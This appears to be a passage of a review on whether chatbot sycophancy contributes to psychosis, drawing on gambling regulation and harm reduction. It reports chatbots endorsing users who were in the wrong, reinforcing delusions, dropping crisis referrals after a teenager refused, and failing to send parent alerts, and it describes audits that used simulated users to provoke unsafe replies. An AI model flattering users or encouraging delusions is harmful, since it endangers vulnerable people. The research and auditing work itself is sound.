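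### Does sycophancy change what people believe?

Evidence that chatbots can change beliefs would make a causal link more plausible. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

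They then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, the sycophantic group felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imaginary quarrels. Neither making the reply sound less human nor telling participants that it came from an AI reduced the effects.

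This is good evidence that sycophancy affects ordinary people's judgement, but it does not show how much of the difference came from the sycophantic chatbot strengthening people's views and how much from the other chatbot weakening them. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation. And being too sure that you were right in a quarrel with your sister is very different from believing that you have discovered a hidden law of physics.

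### Tests with psychotic prompts and simulated users

Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without them. In August 2025 they sent each message to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated the answers. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate reply were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for the others, and for the paid version of GPT-5, about nine times as high.

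*ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) and other reports treated these odds as probabilities, which exaggerates the difference. If 5% of ordinary messages had received a poor reply (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58% of psychotic messages did, which is 12 times the rate and still a very poor result. In an exploratory analysis, messages expressing grandiosity received worse replies than those expressing other delusional ideas. This fits the Human Line Project accounts, in which grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones.

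Harm in the reported cases usually built up over long conversations, which tests using single messages cannot reproduce. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model play the user. Their audit, called SIM-VAIL, combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as seeking support for a false belief. They ran all 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A second language model scored the replies for risk from 1 to 10.

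Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and simulated healthy users received safer ones. Risk rose as conversations went on, and it rose fastest for psychosis and mania. In some conversations, the researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version. The effect is modest, but it shows that one bad reply makes the next more likely.

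With simulated users, researchers can repeat a conversation with one sentence changed, or give every chatbot the same patient, without putting anyone at risk. These tests can show whether a chatbot encourages a delusion and whether an update has reduced this. But simulated users cannot become psychotic, lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so the tests cannot show that the encouragement harms anyone. They also don't show how often real users have such conversations. The SIM-VAIL model was instructed to provoke unsafe replies, so the failure rates in its tests are probably much higher than those in ordinary use.

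Simulations can also be unrealistic. Clinicians found most of the SIM-VAIL exchanges believable. But in another audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting while it reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, and ChatGPT went along with this.

That audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), also found that a model can behave differently through a programming interface (API) than in the app that people use. Most automated tests, including SIM-VAIL, use the API. In 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. Researchers therefore cannot correct API results by assuming that the app is always safer.

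### A product that keeps changing

In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5. This suggests replacing GPT-4o reduced exposure, and a fall in new cases afterwards would support a causal link. But Jutla, who worked on the study of psychotic prompts, told Dolan that the study found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and the paid version of GPT-5. GPT-5 may be better mainly in long conversations, which that study did not test.

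Model names are also an unreliable guide to what users were exposed to. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with another project's results from August. In August, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as protective ones, such as disagreeing with the user. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model had the same name. A study that followed "GPT-5 users" through those months would have combined two very different exposures. By the time the study of psychotic prompts appeared in March 2026, OpenAI had issued at least two newer versions, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

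Two people who use the same version of a chatbot on the same day receive different exposures, because its replies adapt to each of them. A woman who asks ChatGPT to challenge her ideas has a very different exposure from a man who tells it that he is a prophet. The average effect of using ChatGPT could be zero even if he became much more ill and she benefited.

One person's use can also alter another's exposure. Parikh and colleagues make this point about algorithms that learn from collective behaviour, and OpenAI's April 2025 update is an example. OpenAI trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes favoured agreeable replies. People who enjoyed flattery may therefore have made the chatbot more flattering for everyone, including people who had never rated a reply. Standard methods, however, assume that one participant's treatment does not affect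 another's.

Research is still possible despite both difficulties. A company could record the exact model version behind each conversation and keep old versions for later testing. Researchers could then rate how sycophantic the chatbot's replies to each person were and use those ratings, instead of the product's name, as the measure of exposure. This would also let them combine data from several companies.

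### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. He did not intend them as a checklist to be totalled. For chatbots and psychosis, the evidence looks like this:

| Consideration | Evidence so far | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | Young adults with possible early signs of psychosis were about twice as likely to use AI several times a day | Weak |
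| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Danish and US records and the Human Line Project contain similar cases, but mostly where someone already suspected the chatbot | Moderate |
| Specificity: does the exposure lead to one particular harm? | Heavy use accompanies many problems, and psychosis has many causes | Weak |
| Temporality: did the exposure come first? | Often unclear, and many patients were already ill | Unresolved |
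| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Heavier users often report worse mental health, but illness may increase use | Weak |
| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Sycophancy makes people more certain, and chatbots often respond badly to psychotic messages | Strong |
| Coherence: does it fit other knowledge? | Isolation and lost sleep can worsen psychosis, but at least one specialist who expected a wave of patients has not seen it | Mixed |
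| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the harm? | Trials have changed attachment and judgement, but none could measure psychosis | Indirect |
| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm? | People sometimes come to share the delusions of someone close to them | Moderate |

Temporality matters most because a cause has to come before its effect, but it is among the least settled criteria. The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. There is better evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions, since this requires only that the chatbot's replies come before the worsening. The evidence is weakest for the claim that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

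Hill also argued that the evidence needed for action depends on how burdensome the action would be. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed. By that standard, a company needs much less proof to make its chatbot stop endorsing delusions than a government would need to stop adults from using the chatbot.

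## Gambling regulation as a precedent

Bradford Hill argued that modest evidence can justify an action that places little burden on people. British gambling regulation works roughly this way. A gambling company must respond when a customer shows signs of harm, even if nobody has proved that gambling caused it. Most of these signs come from records the company already keeps, and chatbot companies keep similar records.

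### How close the comparison is

Gamblers and chatbot users decide their own level of use, whereas doctors usually set the dose of a prescribed medicine. Most gamblers come to little harm. In the Gambling Commission's annual *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, about 77% of adults who had gambled in the past 12 months reported none of the nine problems covered, such as betting more than they could afford, and 4.0% scored 8 or more out of 27, the threshold for problem gambling. A Finnish study, *Socio-Demographic Factors, Gambling Behaviour, and the Level of Gambling Expenditure*, found that a small group accounted for much of the money spent. Similarly, Phang and colleagues found that a small number of ChatGPT users produced a disproportionate share of emotional conversations.

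A gambling operator records every bet and earns more when people bet more. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) describes a similar commercial problem with companion chatbots. A company that makes its product less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, so regulators need to set a minimum standard for all companies.

Some chatbot companies have less incentive than gambling operators to encourage heavy use. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every reply. Chatbots also have wider benefits than gambling, which mostly offers entertainment. One chatbot may help the same person write code, understand a diagnosis and cope with loneliness. And chatbot harm has no measure as clear as money lost. Losing £2,000 in a month would hurt most people, but sending 2,000 messages could reflect either a delusion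 or work on a novel.

Some proposals for regulating chatbots already borrow from gambling. A New York bill would require companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals", as slot machines do. ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank, compared such features to loot boxes, the randomized prizes in video games, and accepted that they exploit children. But ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises lawmakers against regulating time limits and against repeating the "addiction" narrative. The gambling comparison is strongest where a chatbot app awards virtual prizes. It is weaker for ordinary replies, which vary in how pleasing they are but don't involve betting money.

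### What British operators have to do

The Gambling Commission licenses companies that offer online gambling in Great Britain. *Remote customer interaction*, which sets out some of its licence conditions, requires these companies to monitor each customer from the day the account opens. They must track at least the amount and pattern of spending, time spent gambling, behaviour such as chasing losses, what the customer tells staff, the use of tools such as deposit limits, and account details such as failed payments. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) singles out overnight play, because the highest-risk customers are much more likely to gamble at night than people without a gambling problem.

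An operator's response should match the strength of the signs of harm. It might start with a pop-up that suggests a deposit limit, then phone the customer, then insist on a limit. If the signs are strong, the operator must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonus offers, and it may impose a limit itself or close the account. Software must act on strong signs automatically, but staff must review each case and the customer can contest the decision. Operators must evaluate whether their approach works. An operator that breaks the rules risks a fine, losing its licence or prosecution.

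In one example from the guidance, a customer mentioned struggling with gambling and a recent bereavement, but the operator kept offering bonuses. A chatbot company would make a similar mistake if it kept sending "come back" notifications to a man who had told its chatbot that he was neglecting his children to talk to it.

Operators must also check that they contact at least as many customers as the published rate of problem gambling suggests. For example, an operator with 100,000 customers should contact at least 4,000 of them if the rate for its type of gambling is 4%. A chatbot regulator could use the same check to catch a company whose detection system finds implausibly few people in trouble. The regulator would first need a trustworthy rate from a population survey.

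Customers can also block themselves from every licensed gambling website at once through GAMSTOP, the national self-exclusion scheme. They choose a minimum period of six months, a year or five years and cannot cancel during it. The scheme depends on operators knowing who their customers are, which the law already requires. Many people use chatbots without proving their identity, so a chatbot version would end much anonymous use. A scheme that covered all chatbots would also cut people off from tools they need for work. If it covered only companion chatbots, a determined user could ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the companion.

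The rules are still changing. Since October 2025, the Gambling Commission has required operators to prompt new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. According to the Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026), operators have had to offer limits on gross deposits since 30 September 2026. These limits cap the money a customer pays in, regardless of how much they withdraw.

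In July 2026 the Commission also decided to phase in financial risk assessments, which check whether high spenders are in financial difficulty. *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’* (Evans, 2026) reports that the industry objected, partly because of inconsistencies in the data. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the Commission still had not confirmed the timetable for the first stage. The checks use outside information because an operator cannot see a customer's debts. The equivalent for chatbots would be a company checking its users' medical records, which few people would accept.

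### Gambling and later harm in bank records

Gambling operators see only what happens on their own sites. Naomi Muggleton and colleagues instead used transactions at Lloyds Banking Group, which runs several large British banks, to compare people's spending on gambling with the rest of their lives. The University of Oxford's *Gambling research* (2021) reports that the more than 100,000 people whom the researchers followed in 2018 spent a mean of £1,345 on gambling that year but a median of only £125, because a few people spent very large sums. The top 1% spent 58% of their income on gambling.

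The heaviest gambling was associated with a 37% higher risk of death. People who gambled more were also more likely to miss a mortgage payment, and later to become unemployed or disabled. They spent less on hobbies and social activities, and did more of their spending at night.

Muggleton said it was unclear whether gambling causes these problems or whether bookmakers disproportionately target people who are already vulnerable. Bank records show that the gambling came before the unemployment, which is better evidence of the order of events than a single survey can provide. But heavy drinking, for example, could lead someone both to gamble more and to lose their job. The records also leave out cash bets, and a payment to a bookmaker is not the same as a loss, because the gambler may win some of it back.

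Chatbot researchers could copy the design, which links outcomes that matter to a record of exposure that neither the user nor the seller wrote. Such a record is hard to find. A bank statement would show only a flat subscription fee, and nothing for people who use a free version. A phone's screen-time log might be the nearest equivalent. It would show the hours spent in each chatbot app, including late at night, but not what the user typed.

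The study also shows how fast heavy gambling can develop. About half of the highest spenders had been gambling heavily three years earlier, but 6.9% had not been gambling at all six months before. If chatbot use can escalate as quickly, an annual survey could miss someone who went from no use to eight hours a day and was hospitalized between two interviews.

### Do limits and pop-ups work?

The best trials of deposit limits have had discouraging results, although limits seem an obvious way to prevent heavy losses. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) studied 4,328 new online slot players in Finland. The website randomly assigned players to receive a prompt to set a limit at registration, before their first deposit or just after it, or to receive no prompt.

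| Group | Share who set a limit |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 6.5% |
| Prompt at registration | 45.0% |
| Prompt before the first deposit | 38.8% |
| Prompt after the first deposit | 21.9% |

Over the next 90 days, the prompted groups lost as much money as the others, including among the most active tenth of players. Customers chose their own limits and could raise or remove them after a seven-day delay. Britain's new rule resembles the prompt before the first deposit, so it may lead many more customers to set limits without reducing losses.

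In a trial with the betting company bet365, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that tests policies, tried to get customers to set lower limits. Customers normally picked a limit from a menu that included very large sums. The trial invited 45,000 customers to set a limit, and 4% did. Those who saw a menu with lower amounts, or an empty box, chose limits 45% to 46% lower than those who saw the usual menu. Average deposits over 30 days were £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the lower one and £361 with the empty box, but so few people took part that these differences could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the team increased the number of people setting limits by 23.2% by removing steps from the process, but this had no effect on how much they gambled.

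Compulsory limits have a different weakness, which is that gamblers who reach the limit at one operator can move to another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Swedish government imposed a weekly deposit limit on online gambling. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* surveyed heavy gamblers who had reached that limit at one operator and found that many had gone on to gamble at others. Many also said the limit had helped them.

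These results bear on a proposal in Tech Policy Press for time limits and daily caps on chatbots, which concedes that users may find ways around the rules. A voluntary cap that users can raise might be popular but have no effect, and a compulsory cap on ChatGPT alone might send people to Character.AI. A trial should therefore measure total chatbot use, sleep and time with other people, as well as how many users switch on a limit.

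*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found that pop-up messages had a moderate short-term effect on behaviour, about 0.5 standard deviations. A later review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, found the evidence on generic pop-ups mixed.

A "moderate" effect can also be tiny in practice. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages that an operator showed to anyone who had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. Of the sessions that got that far, 0.67% ended at a plain message asking whether to continue, and about 1.4% ended at a fuller message adding that few people play so long and that playing longer does not improve the odds.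 The paper reports this doubling as an effect size of 0.42, not far below the average in the review by Bjørseth and colleagues, even though more than 98% of sessions continued after the fuller message. The comparison was not randomized, because the operator showed everyone the plain message at first and later replaced it with the fuller one.

Users may find a message useful even if it does not change what they do. Norway's state lottery company sends customers personalized messages about their gambling, and 70% to 80% of people in the pilot found them useful, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Gambling* by IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators. A chatbot company that reported similar approval for its break reminders would still have to show that people took breaks.

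### How a new survey multiplied the number of problem gamblers

Britain's estimate of problem gambling rose several-fold when the survey changed. The older health surveys, in which interviewers visited people at home, put the rate in England at 0.3% of adults in 2021, when the pandemic disrupted fieldwork, and at about 1% in 2024, according to SBC News (2026). The Gambling Commission's newer survey, in which people are asked to answer online, gave 2.7% for 2024 and 2.4%, or about 1.3 million adults, for 2025. The Behavioural Insights Team quoted the older estimate of 340,000 in its bet365 report.

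People probably admit less to an interviewer than to a web form. The Commission says research traced a good part of the gap to this effect. Error in the other direction is also possible, because people who gamble a lot may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about gambling. Campaigners and the industry draw different conclusions. *New GSGB data*, from Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families, says the new survey reveals serious harm that the old ones missed. *Gambling Commission Holds Its Line on Financial Risk Assessments* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the regulator's acting chief executive was still answering critics of the survey in October 2026.

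The choice of survey also affects enforcement, because operators must compare the number of customers they contact with the published rate. They would need to contact far fewer customers if the rate were 1% than if it were 2.4%.

Chatbot surveys face the same problem with even more sensitive questions. In the Commission's online survey, 11.3% of adults said they had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 6.7% in a national survey with face-to-face questions. If interviewers for the US National Health Interview Survey asked about chatbot dependence and an online poll used the same question, the poll would probably find more of it. Neither result would show that dependence was rising. A government that has to switch methods should run the old and new ones side by side for a year.

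The Commission's survey also asks about other people's gambling. Of those who said someone close to them gambled, 4.8% had suffered a severe consequence, most often the breakdown of a relationship. A similar question about chatbots is worth asking because it could help identify users who are too deluded to report a problem themselves.

### Who takes the blame and who pays for the research

For about two decades, much of the gambling world followed the Reno model, which holds that "the ultimate decision to gamble or not lies with the gambler". Under it, operators give customers information and tools, and intrude as little as possible on people who gamble for fun. Bjørseth and colleagues describe critics who see the model as libertarian ideology and want public health measures such as mandatory loss limits and compulsory breaks. These critics object that "responsible gambling" blames customers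 for losing control of a product that companies designed to keep them playing.

The industry replies that most customers gamble safely and should not have to justify their spending, and that strict rules drive heavy gamblers to unlicensed sites. The Swedish survey suggests that gamblers do switch sites, but this also supports a limit covering every licensed operator, together with action against unlicensed ones. Britain has moved towards the critics' position by regulating the product as well. Since 2025 the maximum stake on an online slot game has been £5, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24. The equivalent for chatbots would be to make the model less sycophantic, rather than warning users to be careful with it.

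Critics also argue that industry money steers researchers towards gamblers' habits and away from the design of the games. The funding and the data limited some of the studies above. GambleAware, a charity that distributed voluntary contributions from operators, paid for the bet365 trial, and the researchers could study only existing customers without a deposit limit. bet365 says about half of new customers set one when they join, so a trial that included them would have been more informative. Auer worked for Neccton, a company that sells player-monitoring software to gambling operators. In the Finnish trial, the operator's actual loss figures were confidential, so Ivanova and colleagues had to publish them on an adjusted scale.

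The industry responds that operators gave the money voluntarily and independent charities decided how to spend it. The results partly support this defense, since neither deposit-limit trial produced favorable results for the tools that operators promote. Operators also hold data that researchers cannot get elsewhere. But even honest research can serve an operator's interests if the operator chooses which questions researchers can ask.

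In April 2025 the UK government replaced voluntary contributions with a compulsory levy. According to its *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, while casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and public bodies decide how to spend it. SBC News (2026) reports that charities worry about their future funding, and that the government is dismantling NHS England, which is in charge of treatment money in England.

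Chatbot research depends on companies in much the same way. OpenAI helped to run the four-week ChatGPT experiment and produced the best-known estimates of users in distress. A levy could fund independent research, and companies could pay a higher rate for companion chatbots than for coding tools, as online casinos pay more than betting shops. A levy on revenue would raise little from a popular free companion app, however much harm it did, so it might be better to base the levy on the number of users. Funding alone would not give researchers access to company data.

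### What a marker of harmful chatbot use would be

The duty to look for signs of harm and respond carries over to chatbots better than deposit limits or national self-exclusion. It needs no cap on ordinary use and no single measure of loss. It does need markers, meaning signs that a company can observe and that predict harm early enough for someone to help. Each of the seven categories in the British licence conditions has a possible counterpart:

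| Category | Example in gambling | Possible chatbot marker | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | Far more than other customers | Far more hours than other users | A job that involves chatbots |
| Pattern of spend | Deposits keep rising | Daily use keeps rising | A deadline |
| Time | Overnight play | Long conversations during usual sleeping hours | Shift work |
| Behaviour | Chasing losses | Returning for weeks to one grandiose belief | Writing a novel |
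| What the customer says | Talk of harm from gambling | Talk of lost sleep or abandoned friends | A joke or role-play |
| Use of tools | Raising a deposit limit | Turning off break reminders | Finding them annoying |
| Account details | Failed deposits | Opening a second account to get around a limit | Separate work and home accounts |

The use of tools may be the most promising category. In the Finnish trial, customers who raised or removed a limit lost more than those who kept to it. Among customers who weren't prompted to set a limit, those who set one lost more than those who didn't, perhaps because they already knew they had a problem. A chatbot time limit might therefore be useful even if it didn't reduce anyone's use, because users who keep overriding it have shown that they meant to stop and couldn't.

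No single marker would be reliable. Suppose that chatbot use is harming 10,000 of a million users, and that 60% of them and 5% of the others have long night-time conversations (all figures here are invented). A company that flagged users by this marker alone would flag 6,000 harmed users and 49,500 unharmed ones. If it also required repeated overrides of a time limit, it might flag 3,000 harmed users and 2,000 unharmed ones, but it would miss the other 7,000 harmed users. This is a good reason to copy the graded response. One sign could trigger a gentle question about sleep, and several together could bring in a trained person.

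A marker of harm does not have to be its cause. If a man chats all night because he is already ill, his long hours would still help someone notice him. But cutting him off might not help, so companies would need to test the response separately from the marker.

The markers in the table are guesses until researchers check them against an independent measure of harm. Gambling researchers can ask customers the nine standard questions and see which betting patterns are associated with high scores. Chatbot researchers could follow volunteers who share their logs and answer regular questions about sleep, friendships and unusual beliefs, but they have no agreed questionnaire yet.

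Monitoring chatbot users would also be more intrusive than monitoring gamblers. A gambling operator can detect that someone is chasing losses from the size and timing of their bets, while a chatbot company would have to scan private conversations to detect a growing delusion. It could start with hours of use, time of day and overridden usage limits, and examine the text only if these raised concern. IAGR notes that gambling companies can use customer data to target marketing and incentives. A chatbot company could likewise use signs of loneliness to sell companion subscriptions, so it would need a rule like Britain's ban on marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm.

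## Reducing harm without banning use

*Harm reduction* means lowering the damage from an activity without requiring people to stop. A chatbot company that spots a user in trouble could close the account, but that might cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to.

### From clean syringes to safer chatbots

In the early 1980s, clean syringes were hard to get in Edinburgh, partly because the police confiscated them, so people who injected heroin shared the ones they had. By the middle of the decade, about half of the injecting drug users tested at one local medical practice had HIV. In Amsterdam, from 1984, drug users could swap used syringes for clean ones without promising to give up drugs. A World Health Organization review in 2004 concluded that such exchanges substantially reduce HIV infection. Critics had feared that they would encourage injecting, but the review found no convincing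 evidence of major unintended harm.

The equivalent for chatbots would be to let people keep talking to them but remove what makes some conversations dangerous. The comparison isn't exact, because many users like flattery, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, whereas nobody wants the virus in a used syringe.

Prevention can target everyone, people at higher risk, or people who have already come to harm. With opioids, prescribing limits affect every patient, syringe exchanges serve people who inject drugs, and the drug naloxone revives people who have overdosed. With chatbots, a company can make its model less flattering for everyone without knowing anything about them. But it has to know which users are teenagers to give them extra protection, and it has to scan private conversations to notice a suicidal crisis.

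### Many people at low risk

In 1985 the English epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In his example of Down's syndrome, each baby's risk is much higher if the mother is older, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had many more babies. A programme for older mothers alone would have missed those babies. Rose also described a drawback called the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person in it.

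Whether his point holds for chatbots probably depends on the harm. This invented example has a million users and counts only the cases that the chatbot causes:

| | 950,000 ordinary users | 50,000 vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 1 in 100, or 9,500 cases | 1 in 10, or 5,000 cases |
| Psychosis | 1 in 100,000, or about 10 cases | 1 in 1,000, or 50 cases |

Rose's point holds for dependence in this example but not for psychosis, because the risk of psychosis is so concentrated in the vulnerable group.

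Some evidence, including the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, suggests that ordinary users can become attached. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further analysis of the four-week ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues, reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Such support made up 43.1% of conversations among people told to discuss personal topics and 9.6% among those free to discuss anything.

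In the psychosis cases found in the Vanderbilt records, however, chatbots mostly worsened symptoms that patients already had. But that search covered only people already receiving mental health care, so it couldn't show how many cases arise among everyone else.

Even if nearly all the psychosis occurred in the vulnerable group, changing the model for everyone could be the best way to prevent it. A company usually can't tell in advance which users are vulnerable, and many vulnerable users don't know it themselves. A chatbot that never endorses a delusion protects these users without the company having to identify them.

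### Changing how the chatbot replies

A company can make a chatbot less sycophantic by retraining it or by adding a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT several times since withdrawing its sycophantic update in April 2025. Both its own estimates and independent tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest the replies have improved.

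*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of a protective prompt. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about troubled teenagers, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, the researchers added a prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. It told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and instructed it to encourage support from trusted people and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. A second model then scored the replies on 22 safety criteria.

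| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked best against behaviour it explicitly prohibited. It did not improve replies to indirect signs of suicide risk, probably because a chatbot has to recognize such a sign before it can follow an instruction about it. Many of the replies that improved were still only partly adequate.

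These percentages overstate how often the chatbots would fail in a typical conversation, because each scenario had several versions and Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any of them. In the versions where the teenager accepted an offer of help, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9%. The comparison between chatbots is more informative. Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a teenager's choice of chatbot could matter more than whether the chatbot is told the user's age.

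*Crisis referral* means directing someone in danger to a helpline or emergency service. ChatGPT does this when it detects suicidal talk. A California law signed in October 2025 requires companies to have a protocol for such situations (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI*).

In the SAFE-Teen conversations, chatbots failed to respond properly in close to 75% of the cases where self-harm came up, with or without the prompt. Some gave up on a referral because the teenager had refused one. One chatbot's saved reasoning was that the user didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere, "so chatbot won't push resources". A crisis worker would expect that refusal and try another approach, such as asking which adult the teenager trusts most.

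No company appears to have published how many users call a helpline after a chatbot suggests it, or whether those who do are safer a week later. Without this data, a successful test shows only that the chatbot displayed the helpline's number.

### Reminders and time limits

ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. California's 2025 law requires chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat the notice every three hours for minors. No published trial appears to show that either kind of message reduces harm from chatbots. In the gambling studies, nearly all long slot-machine sessions continued after a pop-up, which is a reason to expect little from break reminders.

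Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may also do little to reduce harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot gain little from being told it isn't human. An isolated person may even feel worse after reading the reminder. Although this is an argument rather than a trial result, it is consistent with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which telling people that a reply came from an AI did not make flattery less persuasive.

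Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* seems to recommend the opposite, since it calls for chatbots to state clearly that they are not sentient. The researchers studied chat logs from people with delusional spirals, most of whom had come to believe their chatbot was sentient. The two positions are compatible if companies stop chatbots from claiming to have feelings and have them answer honestly when someone asks, without interrupting every user at set intervals.

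Time limits are stricter. Character.AI capped open-ended chats for under-18s at two hours a day in late 2025, shortly before ending them altogether. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's September 2026 legislation includes limits on children's chatbot sessions. Users may move to another product, as they may with deposit limits in gambling. A midnight cutoff would be easier to justify than a daily total because it protects sleep whatever the user has been discussing.

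### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Parents can link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account and receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which also promised less friend-like behaviour and a study mode that parents can control. Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that in these tests the refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up but the alerts failed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert.

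In the same assessment, 450 teen safety prompts triggered only two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its account-linking process. Some of the prompts may not have warranted an alert, so two in 450 isn't a detection rate. But parents would expect explicit talk of suicide to trigger one, and those who rely on alerts that don't arrive may watch less closely than they would without an alert system.

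Adults can nominate a friend or relative instead, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact must be an adult and has a week to accept the invitation. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

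OpenAI has published no outcomes for this feature. It told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). The reporters had never seen the feature advertised, and when a new user asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature does not work in voice conversations.

People who have been suicidal seem to want something like it. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her peer support groups had asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that it would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden. The users who most need a contact may therefore be the least likely to name one.

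### When most alerts are wrong

Most of a good detector's alerts can still be false if the danger is rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk in a given week, which is OpenAI's figure for signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that the detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of people at risk, and a *specificity* of 99%, meaning it flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
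|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, about 12%, are correct. The detector has a low error rate in each group, but people not at risk outnumber people at risk by 666 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of those not at risk produces far more alerts than the real cases do. If the false alarms fell on people at random each week, about 41% of users who were never at risk would be flagged at least once within a year.

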